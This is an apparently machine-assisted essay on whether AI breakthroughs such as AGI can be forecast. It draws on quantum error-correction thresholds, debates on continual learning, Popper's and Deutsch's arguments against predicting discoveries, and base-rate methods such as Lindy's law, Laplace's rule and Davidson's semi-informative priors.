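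An ordinary bit shows how redundancy can close a gap like this. Store the bit three times and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote is wrong when two or three copies flip, which happens with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, so a single copy would be better. Voting reduces errors only when that chance is below 50%.

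Engineers can't copy a qubit, and reading one disturbs it. They instead spread the information over many physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit, and measure only whether groups of them still agree. These measurements also go wrong, so error correction works only if components fail less often than a threshold far below 50%. In 1996, Aharonov and Ben-Or's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error* showed that such a threshold exists. If every component's failure rate is below it, engineers can make a computation of any length reliable, and the extra qubits and time grow only slowly with its length. The paper put the threshold at about one failure in a million, which no hardware of the time could match. Their later paper, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, gives a complete proof.

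For the codes that Google and others now use, this threshold theorem takes the form of an approximate rule:

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance, which determines how many errors the code can correct. For example, a distance-7 code can correct any three errors. Raising d by two divides the logical error rate by Λ, which equals p_th/p. When p is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1, so adding qubits to raise d increases the logical error rate. The guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) therefore treats the threshold as the minimum standard that experiments must meet before error correction is worth doing.

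A theorem about errors applies to a real machine only if the machine's errors behave as the theorem assumes. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made this objection in *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?*, where he called the mathematics "somewhat detached from the physical reality". Someone had to build larger error-correcting codes and see whether the errors fell, because more mathematics could not answer his objection.

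Google did this in 2024. As its researchers increased the code's distance from 3 to 5 to 7, each step cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, reaching 0.143% per cycle of error correction at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. To look for rarer errors, the researchers used a simpler code that they could extend to distance 29. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits, which kept the error rate from falling below about one in 10 billion. They didn't know the cause. On an earlier processor, a different kind of burst had occurred about every ten seconds and kept the error rate above around one in a million. The researchers credited a change in the chip's design with getting below that limit. Dyakonov had a point about such discrepancies, but engineers could measure them and had already dealt with one.

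In October 2026 researchers at Quantinuum did much better with charged atoms held in a trap. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, found error rates per cycle of 550, 38 and 5 in a million at distances 3, 5 and 7, and estimated Λ at 12. Errors fell about 14-fold from distance 3 to 5 and about 8-fold from 5 to 7, but the difference may be chance because the distance-7 rate rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) had reported about 9 errors in a million on the same machine, but only after discarding 0.4% of the runs.

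Designers can use the rule to estimate what these results would mean for a larger machine. To reach one error in 10 billion cycles at Google's 2024 rate of improvement, a designer would need 22 more steps, to distance 51, and about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical one. At Quantinuum's rate, the designer would need five more steps, to distance 17, and about 430 physical qubits. If Quantinuum's Λ were 8 instead of 12, that would add one step. These estimates assume that the rule holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, and Google's bursts are a reason for caution.

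A quantum computer must also calculate reliably with the information it stores. Lavasani and colleagues reduced errors in two-qubit logical operations to about 7 in 100,000, but only for a limited set that ordinary computers can simulate easily. They could not try distance 7, because two such logical qubits need 146 physical qubits and the machine has 98. They also worked out the corrections after the experiment had finished. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) lists what different groups had achieved separately by May 2026, including memory below the threshold, correction in real time, and logical operations on small codes. IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits and 468 operations of the kind that is harder to simulate, although it used the encoding to detect errors rather than correct them. In *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum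 processor* (2026), IBM's components were good enough on average to be below the threshold, but a few bad qubits removed much of the benefit.

In Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who wasn't involved in the work, says a scaled-up version could be useful with fewer than a million physical qubits. Quantinuum expects to have a universal error-corrected machine by 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). The threshold theorem doesn't support that date, but the company has a mechanism and a numerical target, and everyone would see if larger codes stopped reducing errors.

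### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment and retaining what was learned. When a colleague corrects an office worker's mistake on Monday, the worker usually avoids it on Tuesday. An LLM's connections normally stay fixed after training. It can use notes about earlier conversations, but it loses what it learned from them if the notes disappear.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, and the obvious problem is that new lessons damage old ones. Take a tiny network with two adjustable numbers, w₁ and w₂, whose answer to the inputs x₁ and x₂ is

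w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The network has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ and w₂ both equal to 1. Now it must learn to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged because the second input is zero. The network then outputs 4 for the old example, an error researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Weights of w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would give the correct output for both examples, but training on the new example alone never reaches them.

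They can reduce it in several ways. They can mix old examples with new ones, which would lead the tiny network to 3 and −1, but repeating even part of an LLM's training text takes a lot of computation. They can penalise changes to the numbers that mattered most for earlier lessons. Or they can change only a small part of the network each time. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta did this with a model that had a large bank of memory slots, updating only the slots most relevant to the new facts. The model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they adjusted the whole network.

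Some researchers have had models produce part of their own training material. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write study notes about a passage and then learn from them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone, but it still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues had a model learn from answers it gave while shown a worked example, and reported much less forgetting than with ordinary training.

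Continual learning has mechanisms and experiments that could have failed, but no threshold theorem. If each batch of new facts lowered a model's score by 11% and the losses compounded, the model would keep only 31% of its original score after ten batches. The losses may not compound like that, but researchers have no accepted theory for predicting how a method that works for a few thousand facts will perform over years in a job. They also don't agree on what would count as success, such as how much a model should learn in a year and how much it may forget.

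It is also unclear which current work leads toward the predicted breakthrough. Companies can give models longer notes and better ways to search them, and that may be enough for many office jobs. But nobody learns the violin by reading notes about yesterday's practice. If important skills are like this, better notes could improve models without bringing the breakthrough closer.

| Question | Large quantum computer | Continual learning |
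|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Spread information over many qubits and correct the errors | Several, each with partial success |
| Measurable condition | Error rate below a threshold, then low enough for the task | None that researchers agree on |
| Results that could have failed | Errors fell at three code sizes | Less forgetting in small experiments |
| Progress on the path | Yes for memory, less certain for full computation | Disputed |
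| Reason to withdraw | Larger codes stop reducing errors | Forecasters seldom give one |

Quantum error correction is roughly at level 4 on NASA's technology readiness scale, where a basic laboratory version performs as the analysis predicted. The continual learning methods are nearer level 3, and even that is generous, because there was little theory from which to predict their results. But the scale favours technologies that start from known principles, and Newcomen's steam engine, which did not, would have had trouble meeting level 1.

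A forecaster who says only that AI will learn continually by 2030 has made a placeholder promise. Naming a method and saying how much forgetting would count as failure makes the prediction more than a placeholder, though it may be no more accurate. SSI may belong in either group because it has not disclosed its method.

### Who thinks AI needs new ideas

People who expect AGI fairly soon often agree that something is missing. Sutskever expects to need new research, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named three breakthroughs he thought AGI would require: continual learning, world models (a system's internal model of how its surroundings behave) and System 2 thinking (the slow, deliberate kind that people use to reason and plan). An outsider can't tell from Hassabis's list how DeepMind would supply these abilities, but the list is still more useful than a date alone,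 because people can check whether each ability has arrived.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its early 2025 report, and 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Their answers depended on what they counted as a current approach. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, were only months old. Someone who thought of scaling as larger networks and more text could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI soon by another route.

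*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind probably requires several new ideas about algorithms. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he sees no good evidence that people have found most of them. He accepts that AI can do more and more tasks, but asks what justifies the inference from that to truly creative work. When a model does something impressive, he thinks people should conclude both that the model is more intelligent than they expected and that the task required less intelligence than they had supposed.

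Demski, who put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 60%, answered that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones reached their limits. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022 OpenAI's ChatGPT added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 reasoning models added training on problems that a computer can check, such as sums with known answers, which raised it again. If further weaknesses appear, researchers can deal with them one at a time, and unlike people trying to make a dangerous AI safe, they can fail and try again. He added that AI could speed up the work of creative people without being especially creative itself.

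Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded. He thought that speeding up research threefold would achieve little if the research was aimed at the wrong thing, and that giving people ten times as much spare time wouldn't make them produce important ideas ten times faster. When Demski pointed to models that had reached the level of GPT-2, an early LLM, after training on about as many words as a child hears, Benson-Tilsen replied that a child does much better than that.

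Demski is more convincing on whether laboratories can change course, but two changes in four years are a small sample. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, and we can easily imagine one change in those years, or three. Demski's examples also show that companies found new training methods, not the kind of idea Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Demski conceded that models at the time made basic mistakes when he asked them for new mathematics. Models have since become much better at mathematics, which helps his case, although Benson-Tilsen could answer that mathematics, too, needed less creativity than people thought.

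### The complaint that nobody has a theory

Some critics complain that no one has presented a theory of how to build AGI. They say that leading figures in AI spend their interviews describing life after AGI without explaining what learning and intelligence are or how engineers would produce them. Listeners who treat these figures as authorities may then believe that AGI is certain to come, although nobody has shown them evidence. The critics' best example is Sutskever's refusal to discuss how a machine could learn like a person.

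If "theory" means a full account of intelligence, the critics are asking for more than the builders of steam engines or aeroplanes had. A mechanism with some encouraging results would be enough to take a prediction seriously. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners, have each published a plan for research towards human-level AI. Several components of these plans are still research problems, so the plans contain placeholders too, but other researchers can at least examine and criticise them.

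Laboratories also have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. But their silence gives outsiders no reason for confidence, because a company with no working method would stay silent too. A secret method becomes better evidence if someone independent inspects it. Nvidia saw SSI's research before it invested, but it was not independent because it supplied SSI's chips.

Another reply is that the missing ideas may already be in print but not yet properly tested. By 1986 researchers had described backpropagation, the method of adjusting a network's connections that AlexNet later used, but it took another quarter of a century of faster chips and larger image collections to produce AlexNet, the result that won over the field. If AGI is in the same position, a forecaster could be right to expect it without being able to say which idea will work. That makes an unexplained forecast less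 absurd, but it doesn't help a listener choose among thousands of untested ideas.

### Reasoning models, as seen from 2020

The five questions would seem less reliable if someone using them would have dismissed a breakthrough that then arrived on time. Reasoning models are a good test, because the first ones appeared in September 2024. Armstrong and colleagues advise anyone judging an old forecast to set aside all later knowledge, since outcomes tend to seem obvious afterwards.

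A prediction made in 2020 that AI would learn to reason within five years, with no explanation of how, would have been a placeholder promise, but it would have come true by most people's understanding of reasoning.

A better-informed forecaster could have proposed training an LLM by having it write out its steps, checking its final answers, and strengthening whatever led to correct ones. The ingredients were available by 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most capable LLM. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself and learning from the results. The forecaster could also have set a clear condition for success, such as the model solving half the problems in a mathematics competition it had never seen.

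The intermediate results would have been much less convincing. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning also works by strengthening successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts will yield about ten good examples. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly yield none, and the model will learn nothing. In 2020 nobody knew which case hard mathematics would be closer to. A follower of Dreyfus could also have argued that getting better at imitating text was not progress toward solving such problems.

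A sensible judge would have called this a promising experiment with unknown odds. The same judge might have said the same of capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017 to help computers recognise objects from different angles. Capsule networks had a precise mechanism and good early results on handwritten digits, but they never replaced ordinary neural networks. In 2020 the two ideas would have scored similarly on the five questions, so a forecaster would have needed other evidence to tell which one would succeed.

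## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

Some philosophers argue on logical grounds that nobody can ever have the evidence needed to predict a discovery. In their view, a forecaster would have to know what the discovery is, and anyone who knows that has already made it. Versions of the argument differ in whether they rule out knowing a discovery's content, its date, or even that it will happen.

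### Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, aimed the argument at Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of history. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he starts from the premises that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and therefore that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics.

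Popper found the second premise convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof but said he had one, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. The predictor would have to go through the reasoning that leads to them, so it would finish too late for its answer to count as a prediction. Popper applied the argument to whole societies as well as to individual scientists.

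If the proof is sound, a society can't predict the content of its own future discoveries. An outsider might still be able to, as a teacher can predict the answer a pupil will get in long division. The proof also doesn't rule out a society predicting that it will solve a problem, or roughly when.

Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed Popper's idea in *After Virtue* (1981) and illustrated it with two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre's conclusion, quoted in University of Turku's *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), covers only discoveries that consist essentially in working out "a radically new concept". His argument, too,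 is therefore about predicting the content of a discovery. If the first speaker had said only that people would soon have an easier way to move heavy stones, he could have been right without inventing anything.

David Deutsch, a British physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, goes much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. Where new knowledge will significantly affect events, he says, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". A player of Russian roulette can calculate the odds from the number of chambers. But when the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving this century, Deutsch called that prophecy, because the result depends on ideas that people have not had yet.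 In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, he rejects the doctrine that it is always rational to express beliefs as probabilities. If Deutsch is right, a forecaster can't defend a 50% chance of AGI by 2045 any better than a firm date, and can't even say that AGI will probably arrive some day.

### Testing the premises

Most people agree that discoveries change history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much more food later farmers would learn to grow.

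The second premise is more open to attack. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell a class that they won't know the answers to exam questions they can't answer, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help AI forecasters much, because most of them agree that what they predict depends on at least one discovery nobody has made yet.

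A more useful reply, which the same article mentions but doesn't pursue, is that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century foresaw television and could describe what it would do without understanding how to make a set. Deutsch points out that people in 1900 didn't think nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had never thought of them at all. Nobody can forecast a technology that nobody has imagined. But people have thought of AGI, and they can say roughly what it would do without knowing how it would work.

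Astronomers have even predicted a discovery in some detail. Uranus was straying from its expected path, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Neptune fits MacIntyre's argument, since another planet was not a new concept. But Le Verrier couldn't tell in advance which puzzle needed only a planet and which needed a new concept. AI researchers who disagree about whether scaling is enough have the same difficulty.

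A forecaster can also be right about a discovery and wrong about the method. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that farmers would run short of natural nitrogen fertiliser, and predicted that chemists would learn to make it from the air. He had good reasons, since lightning and some soil bacteria already turned nitrogen from the air into compounds that plants can use. Crookes hoped chemists would use electric arcs, but in 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to do it with high pressure and a catalyst, and his process now helps to feed billions of people.

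Sometimes we can also predict roughly when a discovery will be made. Suppose a cyclist has forgotten the combination of a lock with three dials. There are 1,000 combinations, so if she tries one every ten seconds, she will open the lock within 2 hours and 47 minutes, and on average in about half that time. She can't predict the number, as Popper would say, but she can predict that she will find it and roughly when.

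She can do this only because she knows how many combinations there are. AI researchers know from the human brain that at least one combination works, but they don't know whether they have a thousand to try or a trillion. They may also be searching among the wrong combinations.

### Predicting a rate

Even if nobody can count the remaining possibilities, a forecaster may be able to measure how fast discoveries have been arriving. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and forecast that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would take that to 77 billion by 2021, and that year Apple released a chip with 57 billion. Engineers got there through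 inventions Moore had not specified, including copper wiring in place of aluminium, new transistor shapes and the use of extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns.

Moore's law is awkward for Deutsch because its outcome depended on new knowledge throughout. Popper's distinction between laws and trends, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, offers an answer. A scientific law holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend only describes what has happened so far and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system repeats its motions and the empty space around it protects it from interference. Human societies keep changing and are not isolated in this way.

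Another trend in the chip industry did stop. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from about 0.1 billion cycles per second in 1994 to 3.8 billion in 2004. At that rate they would have reached about 144 billion by 2014, but they ran at little more than 4 billion because faster chips produced too much heat. People remember Moore's law partly because it lasted. In 2004, someone looking only at the curves for Moore's law and processor speed would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

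Still, Popper was too critical of trends. Like a trend, an eclipse forecast depends on conditions, such as no wandering star passing through the solar system. Astronomers are just much better placed to check them. A chip company could check some of its conditions a few years ahead because it already had the next machines in development, but nobody in 1971 could have checked them fifty years ahead.

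Popper also doubted that anyone could forecast the future of a process that has happened only once. The website Farnam Street quotes his remark that the most careful study of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. But someone who had watched a hundred caterpillars could easily predict what the next one would become. To predict the discovery of a missing idea in the same way, a forecaster would need a record of how long people took to find many other missing ideas.

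*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes such a collection. In 2014 the research group AI Impacts listed conjectures referenced on Wikipedia, with the dates when they were proposed and, in some cases, resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Leaving out the unsolved conjectures would have made resolution times look too short, so the group used a statistical method, common in medical research, that counts each unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least until the time of the analysis. The results closely fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures would still be open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. On that curve, mathematicians resolve about 11% of open conjectures within 20 years, regardless of how long the conjectures have already been open.

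Bergal acknowledges that the sample has several biases. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody proved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They may also find a conjecture notable because it was so hard to prove, which would make it too long. And the estimate is useful to AI forecasters only to the extent that open problems in AI resemble those in mathematics. Still, the group estimated a rate of discovery without knowing how any of the open conjectures would be settled.

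The half-life based on that rate may now be much too long, because it reflects centuries of unaided human work and conditions have already changed. Scientific American reports that LLMs have found original proofs, with little human help, for at least two of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models also solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a set of questions that mathematicians had met in their own research. More people are also trying to solve such problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support, took six months' leave in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he had seen how capable LLMs were becoming. He is now one of the most active commenters on a website about Erdős's problems.

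Popper could fairly say that new knowledge had upset the forecast, as he warned. But The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* recalls an old prediction by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, that during the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics. His prediction didn't depend on how computers would do it. Gowers now says that an OpenAI model has twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

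### Trading detail for safety

It also helped that Gowers allowed a century. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher spent much of his career on the limits of prediction. In *Predicting the Future*, he asks why people can predict some things and not others, and in a 2012 paper on future knowledge he takes a position between Popper's critics and Deutsch. He thinks we cannot know today much of what people will later know. We may be able to say that scientists will solve a certain problem, but we cannot say how until they have done it.

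He adds that more informative forecasts are less certain. Someone looking at a tree may guess that it is 25 feet high, be fairly sure it is between 20 and 30, and be certain it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, "machines will some day learn as people do" is a safer forecast than "machines will learn as people do by 2045", and naming the method as well makes it riskier still. Listeners may well find the detailed forecast more convincing, because it sounds as if the forecaster knows more.

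Rescher also argues against counting the steps that remain. Geologists can estimate how much gold is left to find because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how many discoveries remain, and each answer tends to raise questions that nobody could have asked before. Hassabis's list of three breakthroughs may be a good list of what researchers can see is missing today, but achieving the third might show that a fourth is needed.

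He goes too far when he says that more important innovations are less predictable. Few innovations have mattered more than Haber's, and Crookes had predicted that somebody would make it.

### Confident dates in both directions

These arguments do not prove that forecasting a breakthrough is logically impossible. MacIntyre's is the most secure, but a forecaster can avoid it by describing what the breakthrough would do. Deutsch's would invalidate AI timelines if it held, but people have made useful forecasts of rates that depended on unknown inventions. He is still right about many actual predictions, because anyone who gives a confident date without a suitable rate or a way to count the possibilities is claiming more than they know.

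The same applies to a distant date. Anyone who is sure that AGI is at least fifty years away must be sure that nobody will find the missing ideas in the next forty-nine, which is also a claim about future knowledge. Deutsch thinks that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because people can see a problem before they can see its solution. He gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that the more important fundamental laws of physics had already been discovered. Radioactivity, quantum theory and relativity all followed within about a decade. Rescher quotes another Nobel laureate, Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Wilbur Wright's prediction of fifty years was a similar mistake. All three men knew their subjects very well, but they assumed that nobody would find what they did not already know.

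It is sometimes safe to predict that something will take a long time. No probe launched this year will reach the nearest star within four years, because light takes longer than that. A sceptic about AGI could make a similar case by showing that a human-like learner needs more computing power than companies could build by 2045, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it would need. Without one, the prediction that AGI is decades away has no better support than the prediction that it will arrive within ten years.

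Deutsch would rather people give up such forecasts and build up the wealth and general knowledge to cope with surprises. That is good advice, but a government still has to decide how much of its budget to spend preparing for AGI and how much on hospitals. If it spends nothing on preparing for AGI, it is acting as if the chance of AGI were very small, even if no official writes down a probability.

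## Estimating a date when the method is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how a breakthrough will work usually still knows how long people have been looking for it. Three methods calculate a probability from little more than that waiting time. Deutsch would call the results prophecy. They are at least easy to check, but they depend heavily on what the forecaster decides to count.

### Lindy's law

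A traveller reaches a bus stop with no timetable and learns that the last bus left nine minutes ago. If he has no idea how often buses run and has arrived at a random moment, he is as likely to be in the second half of the gap between buses as in the first. If he is in the second half, the whole gap is shorter than 18 minutes, so the next bus will come within nine. He should give it a 50% chance of coming within nine minutes.

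The same reasoning works for other waiting times. Let a be the time since the last bus and T the length of the whole gap. The ratio a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bus comes within a further time t if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + t). The probability of that is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

*Statistics for lazy people part 1* goes through this derivation, which the astrophysicist Richard Gott used to estimate how long humanity will last. The formula is one version of Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. At the bus stop, this means that the longer you have waited without a bus coming, the longer you will probably have to keep waiting.

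In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who say that AGI is too far away to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He dated the LLM to 2017, when the transformer appeared. That was nine years earlier, so the chance of an equally important advance within t years is t/(9 + t), which reaches 25% at three years and 50% at nine. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years earlier, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years and a 50% chance within 16.

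Alexander chose those two advances because he thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, as the brain does, and will probably use deep learning. He notes that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning without LLMs, while Marcus thinks deep learning will have to be combined with something else. But a forecaster who starts from a different landmark on Alexander's list gets a very different answer.

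| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | Median further wait | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 59 years | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16 years | 5 years |
| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 2 years | 8 months |

The first row suits readers who think that everything since 1967 has refined the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, and that AGI needs something equally new. The last row suits those who think another change like reasoning models would be enough. The formula can't be used to decide which view is right.

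People also write such lists with hindsight. A list written in 2018 might have left out the transformer, whose value at large scale was not yet clear. Similarly, if a 2025 paper turns out to contain the next paradigm, the wait that began with the transformer in 2017 has already ended without anyone noticing.

The formula's median can be far off. Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967 and deep learning to 2010. The formula's median date for deep learning would have been 1987 if calculated in 1977 and 2033 if calculated in 2000, an error of 23 years in each case.

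The formula also lowers the yearly chance of an advance with every year that passes without one. It gives an advance on the scale of the LLM a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the coming year, but a 1 in 19 chance after nine more years without one. *The Lindy effect* (2012) contrasts this pattern with human lives, where the yearly risk of death rises with age, and with radioactive atoms, where the risk of decay stays the same. A falling chance makes sense if a long wait is a sign that the problem is hard. But if AI research accumulates partial results, the way a crew digging a tunnel gets nearer to the other side every year, the chance should be rising.

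Alexander refutes the argument that AGI must be decades away because it needs another large advance in AI. Such advances have sometimes come within a few years of each other. His 25% figure is much less secure than this refutation.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

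(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace thought that history went back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 sunrises, so the rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many people found this absurd and rejected the rule, ignoring Laplace's explanation. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes his explanation that anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons should be incomparably more confident that the sun will rise. Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows nothing about the mechanism, which is roughly the position of a person waiting for an unexplained breakthrough.

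Nobody has built AGI yet, so s is zero, and after n years of failure the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of failing for another m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

so the chance of success within m years is m/(n + m + 1). This is almost the same as the formula from the bus stop, and *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* tries to get Lindy's law from Laplace's rule. The extra 1 in the denominator matters less as the trials get shorter.

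The result depends heavily on the starting date. AI researchers usually date their field to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. By 2026 that makes 70 years without AGI, and the chance of getting it in the next ten is 10/81, or 12%. A forecaster could also reasonably start with AlexNet in 2012, arguing that computers were too weak for any serious attempt before then. That leaves only 14 years of failure, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%.

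The rule gives even stranger results near the start of AI research. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that studies trends in AI, points out that under the rule, people at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the 91% to 99%. The people at the workshop were too optimistic, but less optimistic than these figures imply they should have been.

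Laplace's rule goes wrong in these cases because it leaves out common knowledge. It gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance, although everybody knows the child is more likely to survive. It also leaves out what anyone who has worked in research knows, that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Semi-informative priors

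Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to add some of that common knowledge back. A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and Davidson called his priors semi-informative because they use a little information about how long research usually takes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and hears each year how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

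Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with a much smaller one, 1/N. With his preferred setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance within m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

If N is 2, this is Laplace's rule again.

To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful cases, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an N of about 300. The second class was inventions that transformed work and society, which have been rare enough to suggest an N above 130. The third was everything scientists were trying to build in 2020. If N were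 below about 100 for all such projects, the method would predict more transformative inventions per decade than he thought plausible. The fourth was the AI Impacts collection of mathematical conjectures, which gave an N of about 170. It had the best data, but he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, with 300 as his best guess. With N at 300 and 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%.

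The starting date now matters much less. With an N of 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6% counting from 1956 and 3.1% counting from 2012. The choice of N matters more, since counting from 1956 gives 5.6% with an N of 100 and 0.9% with an N of 1,000. Forecasters who use this method therefore have to argue about which past projects AI research resembles instead of when it began.

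Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. In one version, each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI counted as a new trial. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, which raised his estimate to 8%. In another version, each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system counted as a trial, and the estimate rose to 15%. His central calculation gave the versions based on years, research and computing a starting weight of 30% each, and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

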